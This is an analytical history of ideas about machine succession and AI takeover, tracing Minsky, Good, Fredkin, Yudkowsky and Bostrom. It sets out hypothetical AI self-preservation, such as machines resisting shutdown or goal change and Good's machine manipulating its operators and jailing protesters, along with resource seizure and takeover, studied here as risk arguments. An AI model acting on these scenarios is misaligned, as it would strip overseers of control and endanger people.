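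A year before the article appeared, Minsky called the science writer John Horgan a racist for preferring human science to machine science. Horgan (2026) recounts the exchange in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised version of a profile from his book *The End of Science*. On a visit to MIT in May 1993, Horgan asked what scientists would have left to explore if they ever found a final theory of the mind. Minsky growled that there was plenty to do. Humans might be nearing the limits of their understanding, he said, but they would soon build machines that surpassed them as scientists. When Horgan said that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words."

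Minsky was objecting to the idea that a discovery counts for less because of what its discoverer is made of. Someone can agree with him and still not want to be killed by a machine that makes discoveries, so the remark does not show that he thought it bigoted to want humanity to survive. He added that the important thing was to grow, and "not to remain in our own present stupid state".

The story depends on Horgan's account of a conversation. Horgan looked for irony in Minsky's face and found none. But a former associate had warned him beforehand that Minsky enjoyed making outrageous remarks, and that Horgan should use one only if Minsky said it three times. Horgan reports Minsky making this remark only once. It does fit the rest of what Minsky told him, including that humans are "dressed up chimpanzees" and should dedicate themselves to creating beings smarter than they are.

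Another remark from that day raises a problem for Minsky's own plan. He said he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, but conceded that to find out he would need all of Ma's memories, and would then be Ma and no longer Minsky. Similarly, if you replace and enlarge every part of your mind, the result may have as little in common with you as Minsky had with Ma. In that case, someone else has taken your place, and you have not outgrown your limits.

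### Machines that put their own goals first

Minsky's clearest warning comes from an afterword to *True Names*, a short novel by Vinge about hackers who control a simulated world as if by magic. Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, predicted that people would stop writing programs line by line. They would express their intentions through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would work out the details. He saw three risks in this:

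1. People who leave the choice of means to a servant expose themselves to accidents, and the more methods the servant may use, the greater the exposure. They may discover that it misunderstood their goals only when it is too late to turn back.
2. People deceive themselves about what they want. They imagine that they have clear wishes and merely struggle to put them into words, but the wishes themselves are ambiguous.
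3. People will be tempted to build goal-seeking programs that make themselves ever more powerful. He thought that "the slightest accident of careless design" could then lead such machines to put their own goals first.

Minsky called the third risk the ultimate one, and the second makes it worse. We might build such a machine partly to avoid working out what we want. Minsky imagined a person whose first wish from a genie is to be told what to wish for. But someone who has not settled their own goals has no good way to check whether a machine has the right ones.

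His examples came from fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people from harming themselves, and in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, a computer decides to save humanity from an unsuspected enemy at whatever cost. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had criticised Minsky in 1976 for leaning on such stories. McCarthy argued that novelists' imaginations are distorted by their need for evenly matched opponents and secrets that last until the climax. He expected that builders could make programs obey and explain the consequences of every plan they considered. Minsky's second risk is a good reply to this, because obedience does not help much when the person giving the orders has not worked out what they want.

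According to a note on the web version of the afterword, Minsky revised it considerably. The *“Society of Mind” version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, “True Names”*, a rougher draft also dated October 1984, contains the warning in almost the same words, so he did not add it with hindsight.

An earlier warning from Minsky is harder to trust. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quotes him on what might happen once computers can design better computers: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Minsky adds that people could not simply unplug a system that runs a country's economy or defence, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply. If computers did get control, humans would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and with luck the machines might "keep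 us as pets". By Darrach's account, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything society needs to survive.

Darrach was not a careful reporter. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and he quotes Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The remark about a spiral is easier to believe, because Minsky had written in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves.

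Darrach also asked whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in living tissue. "And why not?" Minsky answered with a smile, adding that the brain is just a computer made of meat. Yet in the article's next paragraph, he complained that he had warned the Pentagon again and again that AI research was getting into very dangerous country. If Darrach quoted him fairly, Minsky was already both welcoming machine successors and warning about AI research in 1970.

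### The chess machine and the Riemann hypothesis

In the afterword, a design mistake gives the machine the wrong priorities. Two other examples attributed to Minsky don't depend on such a mistake, because the machine does exactly what its makers asked.

The first comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalls that he and Minsky discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky told him to write the ideas up, which he did decades later. By Drexler's account, one example was a machine built to play chess that turns the universe's resources into computers so that it can play better. This example does not appear in the 2018 talk, and it relies on Drexler's memory of an old conversation.

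The second example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, credit Minsky with suggesting that a program designed to solve it might take over all the resources of Earth to build supercomputers. More computing power makes a proof more likely, and almost any matter could become computing hardware, including the matter that people live on and are made of, so the program could endanger people without being hostile to them. Bostrom later generalized this argument to the subgoals that very different final goals share.

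The attribution to Minsky is uncertain. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article, repeats it without reservation, but *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words. Drexler's chess machine example may be another recollection of the same remark.

Minsky may not have worried much about either machine. According to *Marvin Lee Minsky*, an online biographical entry, he found such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he was confident that AI would be tested extensively before anyone deployed it. His own afterword gives a reason to be less confident. If people can fail to notice until too late that a machine has misunderstood them, a machine can pass its tests and still have the wrong goal.

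AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof on 20 November after finding it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians said that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

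Claude found the proof without taking over the Earth, working with a mathematician who chose the problem and suggested the approach. Minsky's machine, by contrast, pursues only one result, and nothing stops it from taking what it needs. The proof therefore shows that AI can solve the problem without a catastrophe, but not that every AI working on such a problem would be safe.

Yudkowsky was alarmed for another reason. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can test definitively, including improvements to AI itself. This worry is closer to the self-strengthening programs in Minsky's afterword than to a machine that hoards computers to finish a theorem.

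### Whether Minsky contradicted himself

Minsky's welcome of machine successors is consistent with his warnings if it depended on people making the machines well. He came close to saying this when he told Pamela McCorduck, whose history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, came out in 1979, that a certain number of people ought to be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or "one of the best events in the universe". If so, the questions he asked in 1994 about what mind children should know follow from the warning he gave in 1984.

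In 1984 Minsky warned that machines could put their goals ahead of ours. But in 1993 he described humans as chimpanzees in fancy dress, and if that is what we are, it is not obvious why our goals should come first.

Minsky's dislike of single-mindedness may explain how he could welcome machine successors in general but dread one that converted the planet into computers for the sake of one theorem. He told Horgan that if you like something very much you should regard it as "a kind of brain cancer", because a small part of your mind has learned to turn off all the others. In the 1994 article he was wary of cultures that get locked into forms that resist further growth. The theorem-proving machine would be an extreme case of this single-mindedness, and a waste by Minsky's standards even if one gave no special weight to human beings. He doesn't make this connection himself in either text.

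It is unclear what Minsky would have thought of a curious, many-sided machine civilisation that had pushed humans aside. His reply to Darrach about evolution in circuitry suggests that he might have accepted it, but the remark about pets in the same article suggests that he would have minded.

### Turing, Wiener, Good and Fredkin

In a 1951 lecture that survives in his own text, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control, but he neither celebrated the prospect nor proposed to stop it. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger was remote but close enough to cause anxiety.

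Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried more about what goals machines would pursue than about who would be in charge. He did not look forward to machine successors, so he is included here only for his warning. In a 1960 *Science* article, he considered machines that act too fast for people to intervene once the machines have started. He argued that people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want. This applies even to a machine much less intelligent than a person, as long as it is fast. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he illustrated the point with the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, two stories about granted wishes that Minsky also used in 1984.

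Good changed his mind over four decades, and most of the evidence is in his own writing. In a 1959 paper quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, he said that machines able to design better machines could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

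In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and have them paid well. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have protesters ridiculed at first and later imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

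The same paper considers a world in which machines have replaced humans but are not conscious. Muehlhauser quotes Good's judgement that the utility of this "zombie world" would be zero, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Good thought it preferable to many past human societies, whose utility he put below zero because most of their people lived in misery. Few people who feared machine takeover would have agreed. Good plainly did not think human extinction was the worst possible outcome, even while he was working out how to prevent it.

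His last statement is much gloomier. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, describes a short autobiography that Good wrote in 1998, at the age of 82, when he received an award from a computing society. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his former assistant later gave Barrat a copy. Writing of himself in the third person, Good recalled his old claim that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

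These are Good's own words, but they reached the public through Barrat, who already believed that an intelligence explosion would end badly. Good changed his mind because he had stopped believing that people could keep control. He gave no sign that he had also changed his view of what would make a future good or bad.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, is known on this subject mainly from an interview he gave McCorduck for her 1979 book. He expected machines to have independent goals eventually, whatever people did, though he allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this. He thought it would be very hard to keep something a million times smarter than you as a slave, and that it might not have much to say to you. He thought that in the time it took a visitor to ask two such machines what they were talking about, they would have exchanged more remarks than all the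 humans who ever lived.

Fredkin still wanted the research to continue. He expected computers to become so cheap that a paper boy could save up for one in a month, and then a lone genius could build an AI in private. He thought Weizenbaum's wish to hold the field back was impossible to fulfill, since nobody could license computers and only another AI could detect what the lone genius was doing. Fredkin thought the sensible course was to develop AI in a way that served society as a whole, and to start preparing before the machines got smart, because after that everything would happen within hours.

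He could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry in this way. Some colleagues told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming. He said others agreed with him but thought mentioning it would be a great disservice to the world.

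## How Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about machine succession

Good took four decades to go from hope to dread, and wrote only a few sentences about why. Yudkowsky made a similar change in about six years, starting as a teenager, and argued in public for most of that time. He kept predicting that machines would surpass people and take control of the future. At first he thought people should bring this about as fast as they could, even if it killed them, but he came to think it would kill them for nothing unless they first solved a very hard problem.

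Much of the early evidence comes from the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that began in California in the late 1980s and wanted people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

### "As fast as possible"

In a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity". On it he proposed an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

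He explained where this came from in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he sent in September 1998. As a boy he had wanted to upload himself, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he came across the idea of the Singularity in a library book by Vinge. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

Yudkowsky had been sure that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical and would therefore let him live and make him one of them. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer expected this to protect anyone. Even if they didn't feel threatened, the Powers might take people apart "for spare atoms" simply because it was efficient. He didn't think it would be "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He argued that every earlier generation had died, that humanity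 would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He added that people might not die at all, but said his commitment would stay about the same whether the odds of these bleak possibilities were 0 or 90 per cent.

The point about mortality is close to Moravec's thought that no species exists forever, and it has the same weakness. Yudkowsky's case therefore depended on the successor being "something greater".

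In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos "is to become or create our successors". He thought this would almost certainly happen within the reader's lifetime, although he put the brain's computing power at 100 million billion operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's 1998 figure. If computing power doubled every two years, as he assumed, the higher figure would delay machines matching the brain by only about twenty years.

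He also had a more ordinary reason to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he wrote that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological weapons did. He argued that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, and that the project could move to Australia or China if the law became too inconvenient.

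The same plan defines failure mainly as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevents the Singularity forever. Human extinction would not meet this definition if a superintelligence survived. But Yudkowsky thought most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, so billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure".

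### The argument from the meaning of life

The race against nanotechnology is a reason to build AI only if AI is the less dangerous of the two. Yudkowsky's other argument was supposed to work even if AI killed everyone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, and building a superintelligence loses nothing.
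3. If it has one, people don't know what it is. They have argued about it for thousands of years, so the question is probably too hard for them, but a superintelligence could answer it.
4. A superintelligence that discovers what is right will do it.
5. People should therefore build one as fast as possible.

He worked out the second step for an AI that starts with no goals. In a message to Bostrom and the list, Yudkowsky (1999) had the AI consider two possibilities, that at least one goal has value or that every goal has a value of zero. If the first has probability *p*, the difference in expected value between two actions is *p* times their difference in value if something matters, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. The value of *p* affects the size of the difference but not which action is better. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without knowing how likely that is. In *Singularity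 Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to himself. He gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, and said he didn't worry about it because it cancelled out of his decisions.

The fourth step answers the objection that the machine might exterminate humanity. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed his old reasoning that the objector must mean either that exterminating humanity is the right thing to do, in which case nobody should complain, or that there is no right thing to do, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong.

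This leaves out a third possibility, that exterminating humanity is wrong and the machine knows it but does it anyway. A swindler can understand that fraud is wrong, and may even be good at predicting what honest people will do. Similarly, a machine could work out a flawless theory of ethics and use it only to predict and deceive the people who care about ethics. Knowing what is right would motivate the machine only if it already wanted to do what is right.

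Let *q* be the probability that a superintelligence acts on what it discovers. Suppose that, if something has value, the world gains *G* when the machine does this and loses *L* when it doesn't, and that not building it counts as zero. The expected value of building it is *p* × (*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*). As Yudkowsky saw, *p* makes no difference to whether this is positive, so he could ignore the doubt about whether life has a meaning. But he couldn't ignore the doubt about the machine, because *q* does make a difference. If *L* equals *G*, building it makes sense only if *q* is above one half.

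The second step is also flawed, because things can matter to people even if the universe has no purpose. In that case, a machine that ended human life would destroy something that matters, whatever it discovered about the cosmos. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had thought of value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain. He also noticed that the outcomes would cancel just as well if each were worth 100 instead of zero.

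Yudkowsky knew the standard objection that "ought" statements cannot be derived from pure logic, because they follow only from other "ought" statements. By his own account, he replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, because causes come only from earlier causes. Since things do exist, he concluded that morality, like existence and consciousness, was a mystery beyond human concepts, and that solving it might require new physics. This gave him another reason to want a superintelligence, but no reason to think it would care about the solution.

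Yudkowsky did not assume that people would survive. In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that their fate depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would need atoms for anything, whether they would value humans, and whether they would force humans to become like them. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed every month. He concluded that he had no idea what the answers were and did not need to know.

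### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom identified the faulty step while Yudkowsky was still defending it, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted his objection in a reply to the list on 6 December. Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it was motivated to act on its convictions was "a different question". Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably within a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

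Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". To programme a machine to value human survival, someone would have to define "human". A machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for trillions of years, forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He would have preferred a quick death to that. He also feared that small errors in the original values would grow as the machine redesigned itself, whereas a machine that looked for correct answers might fix such errors. He estimated a 1 per cent chance that built-in constraints could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination.

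Bostrom had added that people would want the machines to be kind to them whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

After changing his mind, Yudkowsky still agreed with part of this reply, that people could easily write down human values wrongly and that the result could be terrible. In 1998 he took this as a reason not to try writing them down, and later as a reason to hold off building the machine until someone knew how to do so correctly.

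In February 1999, Bostrom tried again, arguing that if an objective morality exists, superintelligences should discover it and abandon whatever values people gave them. Yudkowsky should therefore have no objection to giving them respect for human rights to begin with. This is a strong argument, because the starting values would do little harm if Yudkowsky is right and may save everyone if he is wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that he would be happy with Bostrom's proposal as "a rational outcome of the debate". He still worried that an AI might go insane if the goals people gave it conflicted with the goals it worked out for itself.

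He explained the worry two days later in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), where he imagined two AIs with the same precautions, such as not harming humans. One starts with a fixed goal of maximising joy, which he thought was Bostrom's approach, and the other reasons its way to provisional goals. Both soon redesign the part of themselves that handles goals. The first may throw out its fixed goal as a leftover of bad programming, because no reasons support it, while the second can rebuild its goals from the reasons behind them. Even if this is right, it shows only that installed goals are fragile, and not that an AI would reason its way to good ones.

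### Friendly AI as a backup plan

Yudkowsky gradually stopped relying on objective morality. In another message from February 1999, he already allowed that an AI might believe in objective morality, subjective morality or "even whatever the programmers tell it to", depending on how people built it and what it knew. In March, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had "decoupled" his design from objective morality. The AI would assume that one option in every choice was the most correct, and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. In September 2000, he told the list that he was planning both for the case where morality is objective and for the case where it is subjective.

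That November, Yudkowsky (2000) told another list member that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about making AI safe for people, mostly because his default assumption had been that morality was objective. He said he had since got over this and was writing about the subject.

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". The paper explained how to make sure that machines would be kind to people, something he had considered immoral two and a half years earlier.

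Yudkowsky asked designers of Friendly AI to be cautious in the way that engineers are. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Designers should likewise assume that the machine will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, command nanotechnology and have no need to cooperate with people, and that people will get no second chance after a fatal mistake. He thought the stakes justified this, because a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI with power over billions of lives should count for as much as the certainty of a traffic controller with power over a few million.

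Yudkowsky also thought designers should assume they had made fundamental philosophical errors, so he didn't want to give the AI a long list of rules. He separated three problems: getting an AI to make a particular decision well, to learn what is friendly, and to want to learn this. He thought only the last was unique to Friendly AI, since the others resemble ordinary problems of skill and knowledge, so Bostrom's question about motivation became the central engineering problem.

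Yudkowsky kept some of his old hope. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But it would no longer start from a blank slate, because it would be sensitive to their intentions and would follow obvious requirements such as not killing people.

Yudkowsky also remained fairly optimistic. He wanted to be able to look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." He pointed out that everyone who hears the story of the Riemann hypothesis machine, which others credit to Minsky, knows that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand the judgement people use to see this, designers might not need to compromise between safety and usefulness. Understanding would not be enough, for the reason Bostrom had given, so this hope depended on solving the problem of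 motivation.

### A machine that could steer anywhere

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his final break with the old view to an unfinished science fiction story of his. In 2002 he had written a paper about how natural selection produced human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked Yudkowsky whether the AI he proposed was too humanlike. Yudkowsky replied that engineers would probably find a completely alien mind too difficult to build because they wouldn't understand it.

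The story involved a device that makes a chosen outcome happen by physical law. If the outcome is certain, so are the events that lead to it, although nothing in the device thinks or wants anything. Yudkowsky had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and he added the device to the comparison. He decided that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an optimization process.

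The change of vocabulary mattered because the word "goal" suggests a person who wants something and might ask whether it is worth wanting. It is much harder to imagine the device doing this. Yudkowsky now saw an AI as a model that connects possible actions to their outcomes, together with a function that ranks those outcomes. With a different function, the machine would pursue different outcomes. More intelligence improves the model but gives the machine no reason to replace the function. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

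Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1990s design. An AI that serves a goal it has not yet identified has reason to collect whatever would be useful for most goals, and if that goal does not exist, it may keep collecting. He concluded that his AI would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This would have been a waste even by his 1998 standards, because nothing greater would have come of it.

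A reader called Roko objected under the essay that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become one when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description well, but stood by the insight. Roko's is a good objection to predicting from this model alone what machines people will build. It does not save the meaning-of-life argument, which requires *every* superintelligence to do what is right, so a single possible design that would not do so is enough to refute it.

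### His memory against the record

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays need checking. He wrote that he could hardly bear to look at his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. He was also teaching readers to admit large mistakes all at once, and used his younger self as an example of someone who hadn't.

The documents confirm the main story. Yudkowsky did argue in 1998 and 1999 that the possibility that life is meaningless cancels out. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, and that even in 2002 he had not ruled out his old plan. The first recollection fits the two cases he was planning for in September 2000. The second fits a January 2002 message in which he referred someone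 who asked about the purpose of life to his old list of questions and answers, which he called "substantially outdated" but thought should still serve (Yudkowsky, 2002).

He was probably too hard on himself when he wrote in the same essay that, in 2001, he had not yet conceded that his younger self was mistaken "in any important sense". He had told the Extropians in November 2000 that a wrong assumption had made him careless about safety. He did not go as far as saying that his old plan would have killed everyone for nothing, but he did identify the right assumption. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did.

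He also seems to have misremembered his earlier view of the danger. In 2008 he wrote that he had regarded all movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in September 1998 he said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He had seen the danger and decided that it was no reason to stop. This matters because learning about a danger is not enough to change the mind of someone who has already accepted it. They need an argument that the harm would be too great.

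Yudkowsky had also noticed the gap in his argument earlier than the 2008 essays suggest. He recalled that in 1997 he did not think to state his assumption that whatever logic compels any mind to act is what humans mean by "right". That may be true of 1997, but by December 1998 he had told Bostrom that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out except by trying.

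Yudkowsky's strategy changed much more slowly than his beliefs. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he admitted that he did not say "Stop" even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* supports his account, with minus signs next to both regulation and relinquishment, the policy of not developing a technology at all.

### A change about facts and about values

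Much of Yudkowsky's reversal came from a change in his factual beliefs. In 1998 he was willing to see humanity die for something greater, but a few years later he expected that a machine built without special care would produce nothing great. Someone who kept all of his 1998 values could still be horrified by such an outcome, for example a universe of idle computers.

But his values changed too. In September 1998 he had told another list member that giving an AI human moral rules meant imposing "your own moral prejudices" on it. By 2001 he was building Friendly AI around what individuals want, and thought nobody should be able to interfere with a being that chooses to live. While he believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the same moral truth, human wishes looked like a local bias that this truth might override. Once he stopped believing this, he no longer had an outside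 standard for dismissing them.

Yudkowsky kept his forecast but stopped welcoming machine successors, which shows that the forecast alone does not settle whether to welcome them. His change of mind doesn't show that his later view is correct, since he was very confident in 1998 too. One person's history is also weak evidence about why others welcome machine successors, or whether they would change their minds after more thought.

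Yudkowsky also never held quite the same view as Moravec. Moravec welcomed the machines as kin, whether or not they would discover a moral truth, so refuting the argument from the meaning of life does not affect his view. Yudkowsky's later view of intelligence does cast doubt on Moravec's expectation that machines would take their goals from people, because a machine could learn everything it knows from people and still pursue something they would hate. But this would change Moravec's verdict only if he thought that children must share their parents' aims, though he had already counted the wild machines in space as descendants.

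## The case that an unaligned succession would be a catastrophe

Bostrom, who spotted the faulty step in Yudkowsky's early argument, took part of his own forecast from Moravec. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives two estimates of the brain's computing power. The first multiplies about 100 billion neurons by some 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second per connection and perhaps five bits per signal. The result is roughly 100 million billion operations a second, the figure Yudkowsky also used in 1999. The second estimate, Moravec's retina calculation, is a thousandth of this, and Bostrom adopted it as his lower bound. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom noted in a postscript that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's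 figure by 2005.

The paper is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive, and Bostrom dealt with the danger briefly and without alarm. He called it contentious whether anyone could guarantee that superintelligences would be harmless to humans, and expected people to build them either way. One reason he gave was that people might not see the gradual displacement of biological humans by machines as necessarily bad. He did not say whether he agreed. But he did care how superintelligences would behave, because within two months of revising the paper in October 1998 he was urging Yudkowsky to give them strong moral drives.

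### What Bostrom counted as a disaster

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Moravec could have accepted this definition, because it does not mention humans and a thinking machine built on Earth would presumably count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If machines outlived humanity, whether that was an existential catastrophe under this definition would depend largely on what they did with the potential they inherited.

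Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on but never develops into anything posthuman.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman world arises but contains only a sliver of what would have been desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value.

Bostrom's idea of a crunch shows how much he shared with the people who welcomed machine successors. The millennia of "the same old human soap opera" that bored Moravec would be a crunch. Steve Fuller, a sociologist, complained in a 2015 essay for IEET, a transhumanist institute, that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. This fairly describes Bostrom's caution, but his definition of existential risk isn't hostile to transhumanism,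 because it counts staying human forever as a disaster.

A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth on Bostrom's list of possible bangs, which he ordered roughly by probability. He ranked it below nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. His example resembles the Riemann hypothesis machine that others credit to Minsky, except that his machine uses up the whole solar system and kills the person who asked the question. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent.

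### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom's next scenario involves no programming mistake. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attacked what he called the Panglossian view that evolution has produced ever more valuable forms of life and will go on doing so. He wanted to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution won't go wrong, though he did not predict that it would.

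Suppose that people can upload their minds and that engineers learn to separate a mind into modules. An upload can then hire a module to do arithmetic instead of knowing arithmetic itself, another for language, and eventually one to manage its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so competitors gradually take over their share of the economy. In the end, only modules trading with one another may remain, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

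Such a society could be enormously rich and contain structures far more intelligent than any human, but nobody in it would benefit. Bostrom called it "an uninhabited society", and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he compared it to a Disneyland with no children. He explained in 2004 that the loss would be the absence of "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He did not count the replacement of biological humans as the loss, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. Good had judged similarly in 1970, when he put the value of his zombie world at zero. Anyone who thinks that a system able to run an economy must be conscious can dismiss this scenario.

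Bostrom's second scenario is harder to dismiss in that way, because its workers are conscious. Competition has left them no time for anything except drudgery, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humans enjoy jokes, friendship and dancing because these tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did not hurt them much, but the same tastes may give uploads no economic advantage. Uploads can also copy themselves. If one upload's descendants doubled every day, they would outnumber today's human population in 33 days. Bostrom pointed out that a welfare programme guaranteeing each copy an income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Moravec's pension from birth would have the same problem if the pensioners could copy themselves.

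The scenarios also undermine Moravec's hopes for his wild machines in space. He expected them to be fairly decent because a trustworthy machine would find more partners. In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, a later online debate, one contributor replied to this kind of hope that beings who cooperate only because it benefits them will betray their allies once it no longer does, and that this isn't real friendship. Bostrom considered whether play and art might survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. He doubted it, because uploads need not attract mates and could hire auditors to certify their qualities much more cheaply.

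If competition does lead this way by default, Bostrom thought the only way to avoid it was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that could control evolution. A singleton can stop competition from eroding what people value, but if it has the wrong goals, nobody is left to oppose it.

### The paperclip argument, step by step

*Superintelligence* is mainly about how such a decision-maker might turn out to be an AI with the wrong goals. Muehlhauser and Helm warn in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that if an AI became so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals, and those goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. People's goals also differ, yet they mostly coexist, so the argument needs intermediate steps. Bostrom's usual illustration, which he introduced in 2003, is an AI whose only final goal is to make as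 many paperclips as possible.

**According to the orthogonality thesis, any goal can go with any level of intelligence.** This fits Yudkowsky's picture of an AI as a model of the world plus a ranking of outcomes. A system that is extremely good at planning must be able to plan for making a great many paperclips, and connecting it to machinery that carries out the plan would produce a very intelligent paperclip maker. It could understand that its owners only wanted enough clips for an office, but their wishes would still have no weight in its plans. However, the thesis is only that such a machine is possible, so someone who expects AIs in practice to pick up decent goals from their makers can accept it without worrying.

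**Most final goals share the same subgoals.** The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this point in 2008, and Bostrom called it instrumental convergence. The paperclip maker does not value survival for its own sake, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then make no more clips. Similarly, it will resist changes to its goal because a version with the goal of making staples would make fewer clips. Like the machine in the Riemann hypothesis example, it would also have a use for the matter and energy that people depend on, without being hostile to them.

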